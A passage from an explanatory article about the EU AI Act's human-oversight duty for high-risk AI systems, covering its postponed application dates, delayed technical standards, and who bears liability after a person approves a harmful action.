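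The oversight duty also isn't in force yet. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

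The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The Commission requested them in 2023 from the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows the official standards, so until the others appear, companies have little guidance on what counts as effective oversight. A regulator who had seen how often people approve dangerous commands could reasonably decide that an approval prompt that lets a person stop an action is insufficient, even though it may appear to meet the requirement.

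Even when the duty applies, it will govern how companies design and supervise these systems and won't by itself settle who pays after a bad approval. The Act leaves the EU's other rules on consumer protection and product safety in place, and a customer in Nadia's position would have to rely on those rules, national law or the contract.
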